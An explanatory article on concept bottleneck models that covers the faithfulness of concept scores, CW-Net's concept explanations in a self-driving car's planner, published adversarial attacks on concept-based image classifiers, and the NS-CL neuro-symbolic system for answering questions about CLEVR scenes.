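The trained classifier was almost perfect in every row, including the last, where the correct rule did little better than guessing among 36 classes. It had learned to use the detectors' outputs even when they didn't match the named concepts. The object detector probably did worse here than it would on birds, because the artificial shapes were unlike the photographs it was trained on. But a user who saw only the trained classifier's accuracy would not have known that the concepts were being detected poorly.

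The second row shows that wrong labels cause problems when the errors are systematic, since random errors average out during training. For example, if a labelling model reports a boat whenever an image contains water, the concept layer learns "water" under the name "boat". Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that the concept layer stays faithful if the labelling errors are uncorrelated with the network's features, and they suggest measuring that correlation.

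For concepts learned from a separate set of images, one proposed check is to train a simple classifier to tell those images from the ones the model will be used on. The more easily the classifier separates them, the less the concepts can be trusted to carry over. In the reported tests, the classifier's success correlated above 0.9 with subsequent concept errors, and the check needs no concept labels for the new images. Measuring the systematic errors of a labelling model such as CLIP or GPT-4.1 is harder, because someone has to label the true concepts by hand for at least a sample of images.

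## Concept explanations in a self-driving car

Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi developer Motional put a concept layer into the module that decides where a self-driving car goes next, and displayed the layer's scores to the person behind the wheel. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues first described this Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published the research on 2 September 2026.

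The concept explanations were meant to improve the driver's mental model of the car, which is the driver's idea of why it behaves as it does and what it will do next. A person has to take over when a driver-assistance system fails. A driver who misunderstands why the car stopped once may wrongly expect it to stop another time.

### What the planner receives and how it chooses

The car's software has three stages: perception, planning and control. Perception turns the sensor data into a symbolic description of the scene, which lists the car itself, other road users, the map and the route. The planner, which includes CW-Net, receives this description rather than camera images. A concept such as "close to cyclist" is therefore a judgement about objects that perception has already recognised. If perception misses a cyclist, the concept layer receives no information about that cyclist.

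The original planner works in four steps. A generator proposes several trajectories $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_k$ that the car could follow. An encoder summarises the scene as a list of numbers $h$. A second encoder $E$ combines $h$ with each trajectory, and a reward layer $R$ turns each combination into a single number:

$$r_i = R\big(E(h, \tau_i)\big).$$

This reward estimates how closely the trajectory resembles what a human driver would do. The planner selects the trajectory with the highest reward and passes it to the control stage. Kenny and colleagues trained the planner on 80 hours of expert driving with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from recorded behaviour which choices should receive a high reward.

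### Where the concepts go in

CW-Net replaces the reward layer with two new parts. A concept classifier $C$ scores each combination of scene and trajectory for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle", and a new reward layer $R'$ computes the reward from those scores:

$$r'_i = R'\big(C(E(h, \tau_i))\big).$$

This is a concept bottleneck like those in the bird classifiers, inserted near the end of a finished network. During training, the generator and both encoders stay frozen. The concept classifier learns from scenes labelled by type of situation, while the new reward layer learns to prefer the trajectories that the original planner selected. The labelled dataset has 130 million examples, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

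Kenny and colleagues call the resulting explanations causally faithful because $R'$ receives only the concept scores. Anything that influenced the planner's selection of a trajectory must have done so through those scores.

That guarantee covers the scores, but the driver reads their names. Each candidate trajectory has its own set of concept scores, and the dashboard shows only the set for the winning trajectory. In the following example, the numbers are invented and the reward layer simply adds weighted scores.

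| Concept | Weight | Score if the car stops | Score if it drives on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching stopped vehicle | +2 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Close to another vehicle | −1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Reward** | | **1.30** | **0.90** |

The planner stops the car, and the driver sees 80% and 30%. The 30% did not affect the choice, just as the white belly that both cuckoos share does not help tell them apart. The car stopped because of the difference between 80% and 60%, but the driver cannot see the 60%.

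The example also shows that a concept's name may not fully describe what its score measures. Whether a cyclist is nearby now does not depend on which trajectory the planner is considering. But if every score described only the scene, all the candidate trajectories would receive the same reward and the planner could not choose between them. At least some scores must therefore also carry information about the trajectory. This is reasonable for "approaching stopped vehicle", because one trajectory may approach the vehicle and another turn away, but for other concepts it may be leakage.

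### Driving ability and concept errors

Kenny and colleagues tested whether the new layer made the driving worse, using nuPlan, a large collection of driving scenes for testing planners. They ran closed-loop simulations, in which the simulated car's decisions determine what it encounters next. The original planner was competitive with the best entries in the nuPlan challenge, although it did slightly worse when starting from a standstill. With CW-Net, every measure stayed within 1% of the original planner's score.

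Motional's account, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), describes the 1% as the difference between CW-Net and top driving algorithms, but in the preprint it is the difference between the same planner with and without the concept layer. This narrower result shows that CW-Net copied the original planner well, including any faults.

The concept classifier did much less well. The preprint reports a mean accuracy of 54% on scenes that were not in the training data. The classifier detected 77% of the cases in which a concept applied (recall), but only 23% of its detections were correct (precision). These figures are hard to reconcile with MIT News's statement that the large dataset lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, which covers the *Nature* version, also mentions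 errors in concept classification.

Together, the two results cast doubt on whether the scores measure the concepts they are named after. If the planner relied only on the named meanings of its concepts, so many wrong reports should have made it drive noticeably worse. A likely explanation is that the reward layer learned to use the information in the scores whether or not they matched their names, as the trained classifiers did in the experiments by Schmalwasser and colleagues.

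### Three unexpected stops

Kenny and colleagues ran CW-Net on a real Motional car, on a closed course or private lot. An experienced safety driver drove manually between tests, switched on self-driving at the start of each one and took over if the car became unsafe. A support engineer and a researcher rode along. A screen showed a map with the detected objects, the planned trajectory and the concept scores as percentages. The planner was an earlier, experimental version, and Tomov acknowledges that it had notable gaps.

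The researchers selected the three situations in the preprint because the explanations proved useful in them. The situations are therefore good evidence that such a display can help, but they don't show how often it would mislead.

At one location the car reliably braked beside a traffic cone, and the driver assumed that the cone was the reason. But the displayed score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped, although no vehicle was ahead, which suggested a different cause. When the team removed the cone and repeated the test, the car stopped in the same place, and the score and speed followed nearly the same curves as before. After aligning the two runs in time, the team measured a distance between the curves of 1.12 for the score and 1.6 for the speed, compared with an average of more than 200 for random events. Across all the tests, the car tended to slow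 down when this score rose above 0.5.

Removing the cone was a good test of the driver's assumption and showed it was wrong, but it is weaker evidence that the planner had responded to something resembling a stopped vehicle. The displayed score is for the chosen trajectory, and a trajectory that stops may look like the training examples for "approaching stopped vehicle" simply because it stops. In that case, the score would rise before every stop, whatever the cause. The scores of the rejected trajectories could help settle this. If something in the scene resembled a stopped vehicle, the concept should also score highly for trajectories that drive straight on.

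The display also did not show what at that location triggered the concept. Kenny and colleagues say that CW-Net can match a scene to a type but cannot explain why it matches. Their earlier method, the prototype-wrapper network, compared the current situation with specific examples instead of general types, and they suggest combining the two methods.

In another test, the car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the display showed a high score for "close to another vehicle", and cars were parked nearby. The driver took the wheel, moved the car farther from them and switched self-driving back on. The score fell and the car drove off. The researchers fitted a relationship between this score and the car's speed across their tests, and it also predicted when the car would stop and start here.

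For this incident, however, the team used a variant of CW-Net in which the concept layer ran in parallel and its scores did not feed into the decision. The argument for causal faithfulness therefore doesn't apply, and the only evidence is that the score matched the car's behaviour. Moving the car was a less controlled test than removing a cone, because it changed the car's position relative to everything around it, including the zone.

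The cyclist tests revealed the most serious fault. The driver approached a cyclist, switched on self-driving at a speed that felt safe, and watched the car stop each time. The score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout, even though the stops suggested that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. The driver gradually noticed the low score and, in a second round of tests, switched on self-driving at lower speeds.

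A later analysis showed that the caution was justified. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked the input features to represent cyclists and chose trajectories that would have hit this one. A separate, rule-based safety system overrode the planner and stopped the car. According to MIT News, it began emergency braking when the car got too close.

The explanations revealed only a low score, which had several possible causes. Perception might have missed the cyclist, or the concept classifier might have made one of its many errors while the planner responded to the cyclist through other scores. Later analysis ruled these out. MIT News therefore overstates the explanations' role when it credits them with revealing that the planner was not properly configured to detect cyclists. The Rundown describes the order of events more accurately, saying that the display prompted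 caution before anyone knew the full cause.

This incident also shows that such a display covers only a small part of the car. The concept scores explained the planner's decision, but another system intervened and stopped the car. A driver who expected the display to explain everything the car does would have been puzzled by a stop that no concept explained, though in this case the mismatch was a useful sign that another system had acted.

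### What the user studies measured

Kenny and colleagues then tested whether other people would respond to the explanations as the driver had. They recreated the key events of the three incidents in an online study with 120 participants. One group received CW-Net's explanation for each incident, while the control group received a generic explanation so both groups had a similar amount to take in. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief, such as that the cone had caused the stop.

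The average rating was 5.46 in the control group and 3.37 in the group with concept explanations, a difference of about one and a half standard deviations (Cohen's $d$ = 1.58). By convention, a $d$ above 0.8 is a large effect.

The result shows that people believed the explanations enough to give up a plausible alternative. It does not show whether they can tell a good explanation from a bad one, because in each incident the explanation pointed away from the mistaken belief. If CW-Net had wrongly identified a stopped vehicle as the cause when it was actually the cone, participants might have abandoned the correct belief just as readily. Because the classifier has low precision, a study should include such cases. The participants also rated a belief about events that had already happened, which is easier than predicting what a car will do next.

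Later studies directly tested how well people could predict the vehicle's behaviour. According to The Rundown, one tested nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another analysed data from 99 people who had passed attention checks, and compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. This is a stronger baseline than a generic explanation, since speed and steering also help people guess what a car will do next. The researchers reported that concept explanations improved predictions, including predictions about surprising events in the study of 99 people. Neither The Rundown nor MIT News gives the size of the improvements.

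Tomov writes that the team collected data on public roads around Las Vegas and on a private track, but according to the preprint, all tests took place off public roads. This apparent contradiction probably arises because the recordings for the 99-person study came from public roads, where a person was driving, according to The Rundown. The participants therefore saw real traffic, but they did not see the planner control a car in it.

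### From understanding a car to taking over in time

A driver can understand a car's faults well and still react too late. To prevent a collision, the driver must look at the display, interpret a percentage, decide that something is wrong and brake. If the driver spends two seconds on the display at 50 km/h, the car travels about 28 metres while their eyes are partly off the road.

None of the three incidents tested whether CW-Net's explanations help a driver the first time a hazard appears. The driver moved the car away from the parked vehicles after it had already stopped, and the team removed the cone between runs. In the cyclist tests, the driver needed several runs to notice the low score and was more careful afterwards. The explanations are useful to a safety driver who repeats a manoeuvre and to an engineer looking for a fault, but less so to someone who meets a cyclist once, in traffic.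 According to The Rundown, nobody has yet established whether CW-Net reduces crashes.

The researchers call CW-Net a proof of concept on their project page, according to The Rundown, tried in a limited number of scenarios with one type of planner. They also say that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and that the display in a production car would have to avoid distracting them. A simpler display might show a warning only when a concept does not match the car's behaviour, for example when the car brakes near a detected cyclist while the probability for "close to cyclist" stays near zero.

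Any such warning would depend on the concept classifier and would be wrong when the classifier is wrong. If most reports of a concept are wrong on the road too, drivers who respond to every one will often take over for no reason, and others will learn to ignore the display. A test in a driving simulator could measure both risks. Some drivers would see the concept display, and others would see only speed and steering information. The planner would fail at moments neither group expected. Researchers would compare collisions, braking times and unnecessary takeovers, and track how long each driver looked away from the road.

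## Adversarial attacks on models with a concept layer

None of the tests on CW-Net or the bird classifiers involved an attacker. Several researchers have since attacked models with a concept layer, mostly on the CUB bird photographs. Some report that concepts make a classifier harder to fool, while others report that they give an attacker one more thing to manipulate. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies define a successful attack differently.

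### Three ways an attack can succeed

The table reuses the two cuckoos and the invented weights from the earlier example. The photograph shows a black-billed cuckoo, which the model classifies correctly until someone alters the pixels.

| Concept | Before the attack | Label changes | Explanation changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow bill | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Plain brown wings | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
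| White belly | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Long tail | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Large white tail spots | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| **Predicted species** | Black-billed | Yellow-billed | Black-billed | Yellow-billed |

When the attack changes only the label, every concept score stays on the same side of 0.5. The concepts still describe a black-billed cuckoo, but three small shifts in the scores are together enough to make the model predict the wrong species. Rounding the scores to yes or no would undo this attack.

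When an attack changes only the explanation, the user gets the right species with a false explanation. This is easy here because "white belly" and "long tail" count equally for both cuckoos.

When an attack changes both the concepts and the label, the false concepts support the false label, so there is no visible inconsistency inside the model. The security argument for concept layers depends on such attacks being difficult. Robust accuracy can't show whether they are, because it counts every changed label the same way, whether or not the concepts changed too, and leaves out attacks that falsify only the explanation.

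### Falsifying the explanation and keeping the label

Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, studied attacks on the explanation. They looked for a perturbation that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; G\big(g(x),\, g(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{with the predicted label unchanged,}$$

where $g$ computes the concept scores and $G$ counts how many of the targeted concepts cross the threshold between absent and present. An erasure attack removes concepts that the model had reported, an introduction attack adds false ones, and a confounding attack does both. In their knee X-ray example, the attacker raises the score for bone spurs on the femur while the arthritis grade stays the same. A doctor who trusted the explanation might prescribe drugs or surgery for a problem that doesn't exist.

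The attacker knows the model's weights and targets the concept scores directly, which makes this an adaptive attack. Sinha and colleagues report that it worked on CUB, on knee X-rays and on Concept MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with added labels such as "curved lines". Concepts were easier to change after joint training than after sequential training. They attribute the difference to the species labels, which in joint training can tie the concept scores to accidental features of the images. As a compromise, they train only the concept layer for the first half of training, then the whole model at a lower learning rate for the second half.

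After such an attack, the explanation is wrong about the image but still faithful to the computation, since the false concept scores did produce the label. An ordinary network has no concept scores to falsify, so these results identify a risk that the concept layer adds. They don't show whether the layer makes the label easier or harder to change.

Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, compare ten designs and describe only two as robust to perturbations. Both are concept embedding models, whose displayed scores omit some of the information the model uses.

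### Whether the label is harder to change

Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024) make the main case in favour of concept layers in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*. They compared sequential and joint CBMs with an ordinary network on CUB and Concept MNIST. The three CUB models had the same layers, Inception-v3 followed by a linear layer, and differed only in training. The researchers attacked the models using projected gradient descent (PGD), the repeated small steps along the gradient described earlier, with full knowledge of the weights.

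On CUB, the ordinary network was more accurate than the CBMs on unaltered photographs and for $\varepsilon$ between 0.0005 and 0.001, but less accurate above that range. At $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the sequential CBM was 10.7 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary network and 9.0 points more accurate than the joint CBM. On Concept MNIST, the sequential CBM was 3.7 points more accurate than the ordinary network once $\varepsilon$ passed 0.1.

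These attacks are small for photographs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and saving the image as an ordinary file would erase it. The largest gap appears at 1.3 steps, but the common benchmark of 8/255 allows eight, and the lead may not hold at that size.

Rasheed and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. They measure vulnerability by the length of the gradient $\nabla_x f(g(x))$, which the chain rule splits into a factor for the concept layer and a factor for the final layer. They argue that the product must be smaller than the gradient of an ordinary network because the concept layer discards irrelevant variation. But the ordinary network in their experiments has the same layers, so the same chain rule applies to it. The argument assumes that training on concepts makes the gradient smaller, which needs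 to be measured.

The experiment with extra concepts also gives the theory little support. It added concepts such as closed loops and line intersections to Concept MNIST one at a time. The ordinary network was the least robust throughout. The joint CBM was about as weak until it had four added concepts, then overtook the sequential model, and after that its accuracy under attack rose and fell. If each concept were a separate obstacle for the attacker, robustness should have risen more steadily.

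### When a weak attack looks like a strong model

A model can also do well against an attack because the attack has no usable gradient to follow, as in the earlier example of rounded pixels. This is called gradient masking, and it can happen in a CBM that converts raw concept scores $s$ into probabilities $c = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The slope of this function is $c(1-c)$, which is 0.25 when $c = 0.5$ but about 0.00005 when $s = 10$. The gradient of the label's loss then depends almost entirely on the concepts with probabilities far from 0 and 1. The attack does little to change the other concepts, even if a slightly larger change to the image would have flipped them.

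An evaluator can test for this by attacking the raw scores $s$ instead of the probabilities, by using an attack that needs no gradient, or by making adversarial images on the ordinary network and showing them to the CBM. If any of these succeeds where PGD failed, the model only appeared robust. Rasheed and colleagues report no such check. They did use two other attacks, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, which search for the smallest change that alters the label, but only on adversarially trained models. They therefore show the advantage of the normally trained sequential CBM only against PGD.

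### What adversarial training adds and costs

Adversarial training includes attacked images among the training images, so that the network learns to classify both. Rasheed and colleagues minimised

$$\alpha\, L(f(x), y) + (1-\alpha)\, L(f(x+\delta), y),$$

where $\delta$ comes from a PGD attack on the current model and $\alpha$ sets the weight of unaltered images. The method requires a fresh attack on each image throughout training, which makes it slow. Satkiewicz (2024), in *Towards White Box Deep Learning*, adds that it also needs a lot of data.

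Adversarial training reversed the result on CUB. The ordinary network was then about 9% more accurate under attack than the CBMs. It was also more robust to values of $\varepsilon$ not used in training, and to the Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool attacks. On the digits, the ordinary network was slightly better under PGD, the joint CBM was better at almost every setting under Carlini–Wagner, and the sequential CBM was better under DeepFool for $\varepsilon$ above 0.1.

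Rasheed and colleagues suggest that an ordinary network adapts more easily because it isn't confined to a fixed set of concepts, but they still conclude that CBMs are inherently more robust. After adversarial training, however, the concept layer was a disadvantage. That comparison matters more to someone choosing a bird classifier that may be attacked, because they wouldn't deploy either model undefended.

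Their results also depend on the baseline. The sequential CBM was more robust than an undefended ordinary network at one attack size, but less robust than that network at smaller sizes and less robust than a defended network, although its interpretability was the same in every comparison. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) extends attacks of this kind to models that combine concept scores through probabilistic rules, a design closer to the traffic-sign checkers discussed later.

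### Attacks on the concept scores themselves

Instead of altering pixels, an attacker might alter the concept scores directly. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, calculates how far the scores must move before the label changes. With a linear last layer there is a formula. If $w_y$ and $w_t$ are the weights of the current species and a rival, and the current species leads by a margin $m$, the shortest change that makes them tie is

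$$\delta_c = \frac{m}{\|w_t - w_y\|^2}\,(w_t - w_y).$$

For the cuckoo in the table, the margin is 0.5 and the weights differ by 4 for the bill, −1 for the wings and 2 for the tail spots. The shortest change that reaches the decision boundary has length 0.11. It raises "yellow bill" from 0.05 to about 0.15 and "tail spots" from 0.10 to about 0.15, and lowers "brown wings" very slightly. Any larger change in the same direction gives the wrong species. No concept comes near 0.5, so the smallest successful attack leaves the explanation unchanged.

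Sridhar tested a CBM with a ResNet-18 network on 15 of the 200 CUB species, using all 312 attributes. The undefended model was 72.2% accurate, and its average distance to a wrong label was 0.46. The SPECTRA defence adds a term to the training loss that favours larger distances. According to the abstract, SPECTRA raises the average distance to over 4,200 and lowers accuracy by 2.2%.

The results table does not support that pairing. At a distance of about 4,250, accuracy is 61.6%, a loss of more than ten points. The setting that lowers accuracy by about two points has a distance of 14.3. Stronger settings reach a distance of 49 million, with accuracy at 54.9%.

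The large distances are also impossible as described. All 312 scores lie between 0 and 1, so no two sets of scores can be more than $\sqrt{312} \approx 17.7$ apart. If a model gives different labels to different birds, then changing any bird's scores by at most 17.7 is enough to produce a wrong label. The calculation that gave 4,250 must have missed closer attacks or measured something else, so that value can't be read as a margin of safety.

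Even a correct distance between concept scores would guarantee little about images. Sridhar proves that changing the scores by $\|\delta_c\|$ requires a pixel change of at least $\|\delta_c\|/L$, where $L$ limits how fast the scores can change with the pixels. In a deep network $L$ can be very large, which makes this minimum tiny, and Sridhar gives no measured value for $L$. Two albatross photographs illustrate pixel attacks that fooled the undefended model but failed against SPECTRA. The paper reports no robust accuracy for the whole test set.

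Attackers could realistically gain direct access to concept scores in some settings, since CBMs let users correct concepts by hand. They can also tamper with the training data. Sinha and Zhang describe a backdoor attack by Lai and colleagues in which a chosen combination of concepts triggers the model to predict the attacker's label. As a defence, Lai's group later proposed a majority vote among several simpler classifiers.

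### Changing what the picture shows

In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) set out to resolve the dispute between Sinha's and Rasheed's groups. They describe the two groups' results as conflicting because the groups defined robustness differently. Sinha's group measured whether concepts change, and Rasheed's group measured whether labels change. But both groups found sequential training more robust than joint training, so their results agree where their work overlaps.

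Zhang and colleagues attack classifiers through an image generator rather than by changing pixels or concept scores directly. The generator is a network that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a picture of a bird. It has a layer of 15 concepts that the researchers can switch on or off before it draws the picture. Their "geometric perturbation" shifts $z$ slightly, which changes the whole image smoothly. Their "semantic perturbation" switches some of the concepts. The classifiers then label the new picture.

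The study compared a ResNet-50 with a post-hoc CBM built on the same network, using only generated images on which the two agreed, so clean accuracy is 100% by design. Small random shifts of $z$ changed the label for 27.1% of images in the ResNet-50 and 31.4% in the CBM. Switching five random concepts changed it for 77.7% and 80.1%, respectively. The CBM did slightly worse at every setting on birds, but after correction for multiple tests, only the difference at five concepts was statistically significant.

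The order partly reversed when an attack searched for the worst change instead of making a random one. Zhang and colleagues ran APGD-CE, an improved form of PGD, through the classifier and the generator together.

| Attack | Size | Ordinary network | CBM | Ordinary, smoothed | CBM, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of $z$ | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% | 33.5% | 47% |
| Shift of $z$ | 0.03 | 8% | 23.5% | 16.5% | 33.5% |
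| Change of concepts | 0.01 | 72% | 60.5% | 80.5% | 71% |
| Change of concepts | 0.03 | 44% | 41% | 58.5% | 55.5% |

The figures are robust accuracies. The CBM withstood shifts of $z$ better but changes to the concepts worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the concept layer filters out some irrelevant variation but gives the attacker a new target. They call the evaluation a stress test rather than a head-to-head comparison, which is fair because its only attack is gradient-based.

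A post-hoc CBM is also an odd test of filtering because it leaves the original network unchanged. Both models extract the same features from the pixels, so the differences in the table can come only from how their final layers use those features. A CBM whose whole network learned from concept labels, like Rasheed's, might behave differently.

Many of the changed labels may not be mistakes. If the generator gives a bird a different bill, wing colour and belly, the picture may show another species, and a good classifier should change its answer. Shifts of $z$ have the same problem, because a shift of length 0.3 changed about two of the 15 concepts on average. The study thus measures how sensitive the models are to changes in the image, and a designer may want a model to be sensitive to some changes, such as a stop sign turning blue.

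### What randomized smoothing guarantees

The smoothed columns come from randomized smoothing, a method that gives a guarantee against every attack below a certain size, including those nobody has invented yet. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to its input many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most frequent label. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the top label and the runner-up have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, no shift shorter than

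$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the guaranteed radius is 0.05 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.13.

Zhang and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 1,000 noisy copies per image, so each guarantee holds with 95% confidence. The guarantees cover shifts of $z$ but not stickers or changed pixels. The concept layer again brought no gain. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the ordinary network kept the right label for 81.7% of the birds with an average radius of 0.103, and the CBM for 77.2% with a radius of 0.092.

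For semantic changes, the noise switches each concept at random, and the radius is the number of concepts an attacker can switch without changing the prediction. On birds, the average radius was below 0.01 concepts for both models, so almost no image had a guarantee against even one switched concept. On RIVAL-10, a dataset with ten easily distinguished classes, both models could tolerate about three switched concepts out of 18. The similarity between classes mattered far more than whether the model had a concept layer.

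The choice of underlying network also affected the results. Zhang and colleagues made RIVAL-10 harder by adding ten classes that resemble the original ones. With ResNet-50, random shifts of length 0.3 changed 8.0% of the ordinary network's labels and 6.1% of the CBM's. With DenseNet-161, they changed 6.7% and 10.0%, so the CBM went from more stable than the ordinary network to less stable, although the task and concepts were the same. A study that tested only one underlying network could have reported either result. PixPNet, which classifies birds by comparing their parts with learned examples, changed its label more often than the ordinary network in all four random tests that Zhang and colleagues report.

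### A readable model that any attack can fool

Satkiewicz tested the link between interpretability and robustness on a much smaller problem, telling a handwritten 3 from a 5. His network has four layers and about 5,000 parameters. Its core is a set of eight line shapes, such as the upper curve of a 3, each of which it can shift, turn or stretch slightly to fit the image. A final layer checks that at least one shape from a 3 is present and none from a 5. A person can look at the shapes and see why the network gave its answer.

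A classifier that applies these readable shapes directly to the pixels is easy to fool. Without adversarial training, the complete network was 99.5% accurate on unaltered digits and about 92% accurate under AutoAttack at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients. Most of the robustness came from a layer in front of the shapes that sorts pixels into off, undecided and on. By itself, this layer raised robust accuracy from 0% to about 86%. A second layer, which checks whether each pixel lies on a bright line, added about six points. Random noise in the training images was also essential, accounting for about 62 points.

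The first layer works because it treats pixel values below 0.365 as off and values above 0.556 as on. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7, so neither leaves its category. This protection doesn't depend on a masked gradient, but it starts to fail once the attacker can change pixels by about 0.37, which is enough to move a black pixel out of the "off" category. White pixels leave the "on" category at about 0.44.

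Satkiewicz points out that most interpretable models, including concept bottleneck models (CBMs), put their readable part on top of a conventional network and so inherit its vulnerability to adversarial attacks. His remedy suits handwritten digits, whose pixels are mostly pure black or white, although robust accuracy fell to about 80% when he extended the network to all ten digits. A photograph of a bird has many intermediate values, and many of its pixels would lie close enough to a threshold for an attacker to push them across.

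## Answering questions about scenes by running symbolic programs

Unlike a bird classifier, which combines its concepts in the same way for every photograph, a system that answers questions about scenes must combine them differently for each question. For example, "How many red cubes are left of the sphere?" and "Is the sphere the same colour as the cube?" share most of their concepts but require different steps. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) describes NS-CL, a system that translates each question into a short program and runs it on the objects in the image. Users can read the program and the result of every step.

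This approach was tested mainly on CLEVR, a benchmark of computer-rendered scenes. Each scene contains a few cubes, spheres and cylinders that differ in colour, size and material. Software generates the questions from hidden programs, so the correct answer is always known.

### From a question to a program

NS-CL first runs an object detector, Mask R-CNN, which draws a box around each object. A second network computes features from the box and from the whole picture, and joins them into a description $o_i$ of object $i$. For each attribute, such as colour, NS-CL has a small network $u$ that converts the description into a point in a space for that attribute. Every colour is a learned direction $v$ in the colour space, and the probability that an object is red depends on how closely the two line up:

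$$P(\text{object } i \text{ is red}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\cos\big(u^{\text{colour}}(o_i),\, v^{\text{red}}\big) - \gamma}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are constants. With invented values of $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.1$, a cosine of 0.82 gives a probability of 0.96, and a cosine of 0.36 gives 0.20. Relations such as "left of" are scored similarly, using the joined descriptions of two objects.

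Meanwhile, a language network translates the question into a program built from 13 operations. Hand-written rules first mark the words that name concepts. The question about red cubes becomes:

`Count(Filter(cube, Filter(red, Relate(left, Filter(sphere, Scene)))))`

The program runs from the innermost operation outward. It takes all the objects in the scene, finds the sphere, finds everything to its left, keeps the red objects, keeps the cubes among those, and counts them.

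NS-CL learns concepts and how to translate questions into programs from images, questions and answers, without colour labels or example programs. When an answer is wrong, backpropagation passes the error back through the program to the concept scores. The translator tries different programs, and training favours those that give the right answer. A wrong program can give the right answer by luck, for example when "the red object left of the cube" and "the red object left of the sphere" are the same object in a scene. Mao and colleagues rely on many scenes to expose such programs. They also had to start training with easy questions about scenes of no more than three objects. Without the limit on objects, the concept scores stayed at the level of guessing.

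### One question, step by step

Suppose a scene contains four objects. A red cube (A) and a brown cube in shadow (B) are to the left of a green sphere (C), and another red cube (D) is to its right. The probabilities below are invented, but the arithmetic is the same as in NS-CL.

| Step | A: red cube | B: brown cube | C: sphere | D: red cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All objects in the scene | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
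| Filter: sphere | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Choose one object | <0.01 | <0.01 | >0.99 | <0.01 |
| Relate: left of it | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Filter: red | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Filter: cube | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

A filter gives each object the smaller of its number from the previous step and its score for the new concept. Object D, for example, scores 0.97 for "red" but stays at 0.04 because it is not left of the sphere. "The sphere" refers to a single object, so the program converts the scores into odds and divides each by the total, as shown in the third row. C's odds are 49 to 1 and the others' are tiny, so C gets more than 99%. The next step calculates how likely each object is to be left of each candidate and weights the results by these percentages.

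The count is the sum of the last row, 1.21. When NS-CL answers a question, it can round every step to yes or no, which gives the correct answer, 1. During training it keeps the fractions, because backpropagation needs a result that changes smoothly with the scores. A count of 1.21 is too high, so training would lower the "red" scores, A's as well as B's, since the answer doesn't show which object caused the excess. Training needs other questions, such as "What colour is the large cube?", to identify that object.

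If NS-CL had answered 2, a user could see from the table that it had mistaken the brown cube, B, for a red one, but not where B's score for "red" came from. Each object's description includes features of the whole picture, which help with relative properties such as size, so B's score may partly depend on the red cube beside it. Bird classifiers had a similar problem when their scores for the wing depended on the head.

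### Accuracy on CLEVR and on photographs

NS-CL answered 98.9% of CLEVR's questions correctly, compared with 92.6% for people. MAC, the best rival that also learned without example programs, matched that score, and TbD, which had 700,000 example programs, reached 99.1%. When Mao and colleagues trained the models on a tenth of the images or fewer, NS-CL still reached 98.9%, while MAC fell to 67.3% and TbD to 54.2%.

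The comparison slightly favours NS-CL, because its object detector had already learned from 4,000 CLEVR images with hand-drawn or generated boxes. But an object detector alone does not explain the lead, since versions of MAC and TbD that received object features did even worse, with 51.2% and 52.6%. NS-CL needs fewer examples because its designers wrote the operations in advance, so it does not have to learn how to count or filter.

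The fixed operations also helped with harder questions. After training on short questions about scenes with fewer than six objects, NS-CL answered 98.8% correctly on the full range of scenes and questions, compared with 91.9% for TbD. Both used a translator already trained on the full range of questions, so the test covers concepts and execution but not translation.

These results date from 2019 and come from scenes made up of three shapes and eight colours. Mao and colleagues also tested NS-CL on photographs with questions written by people, where it performed only about as well as MAC and a simpler network.

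### A false cue that symbols exposed

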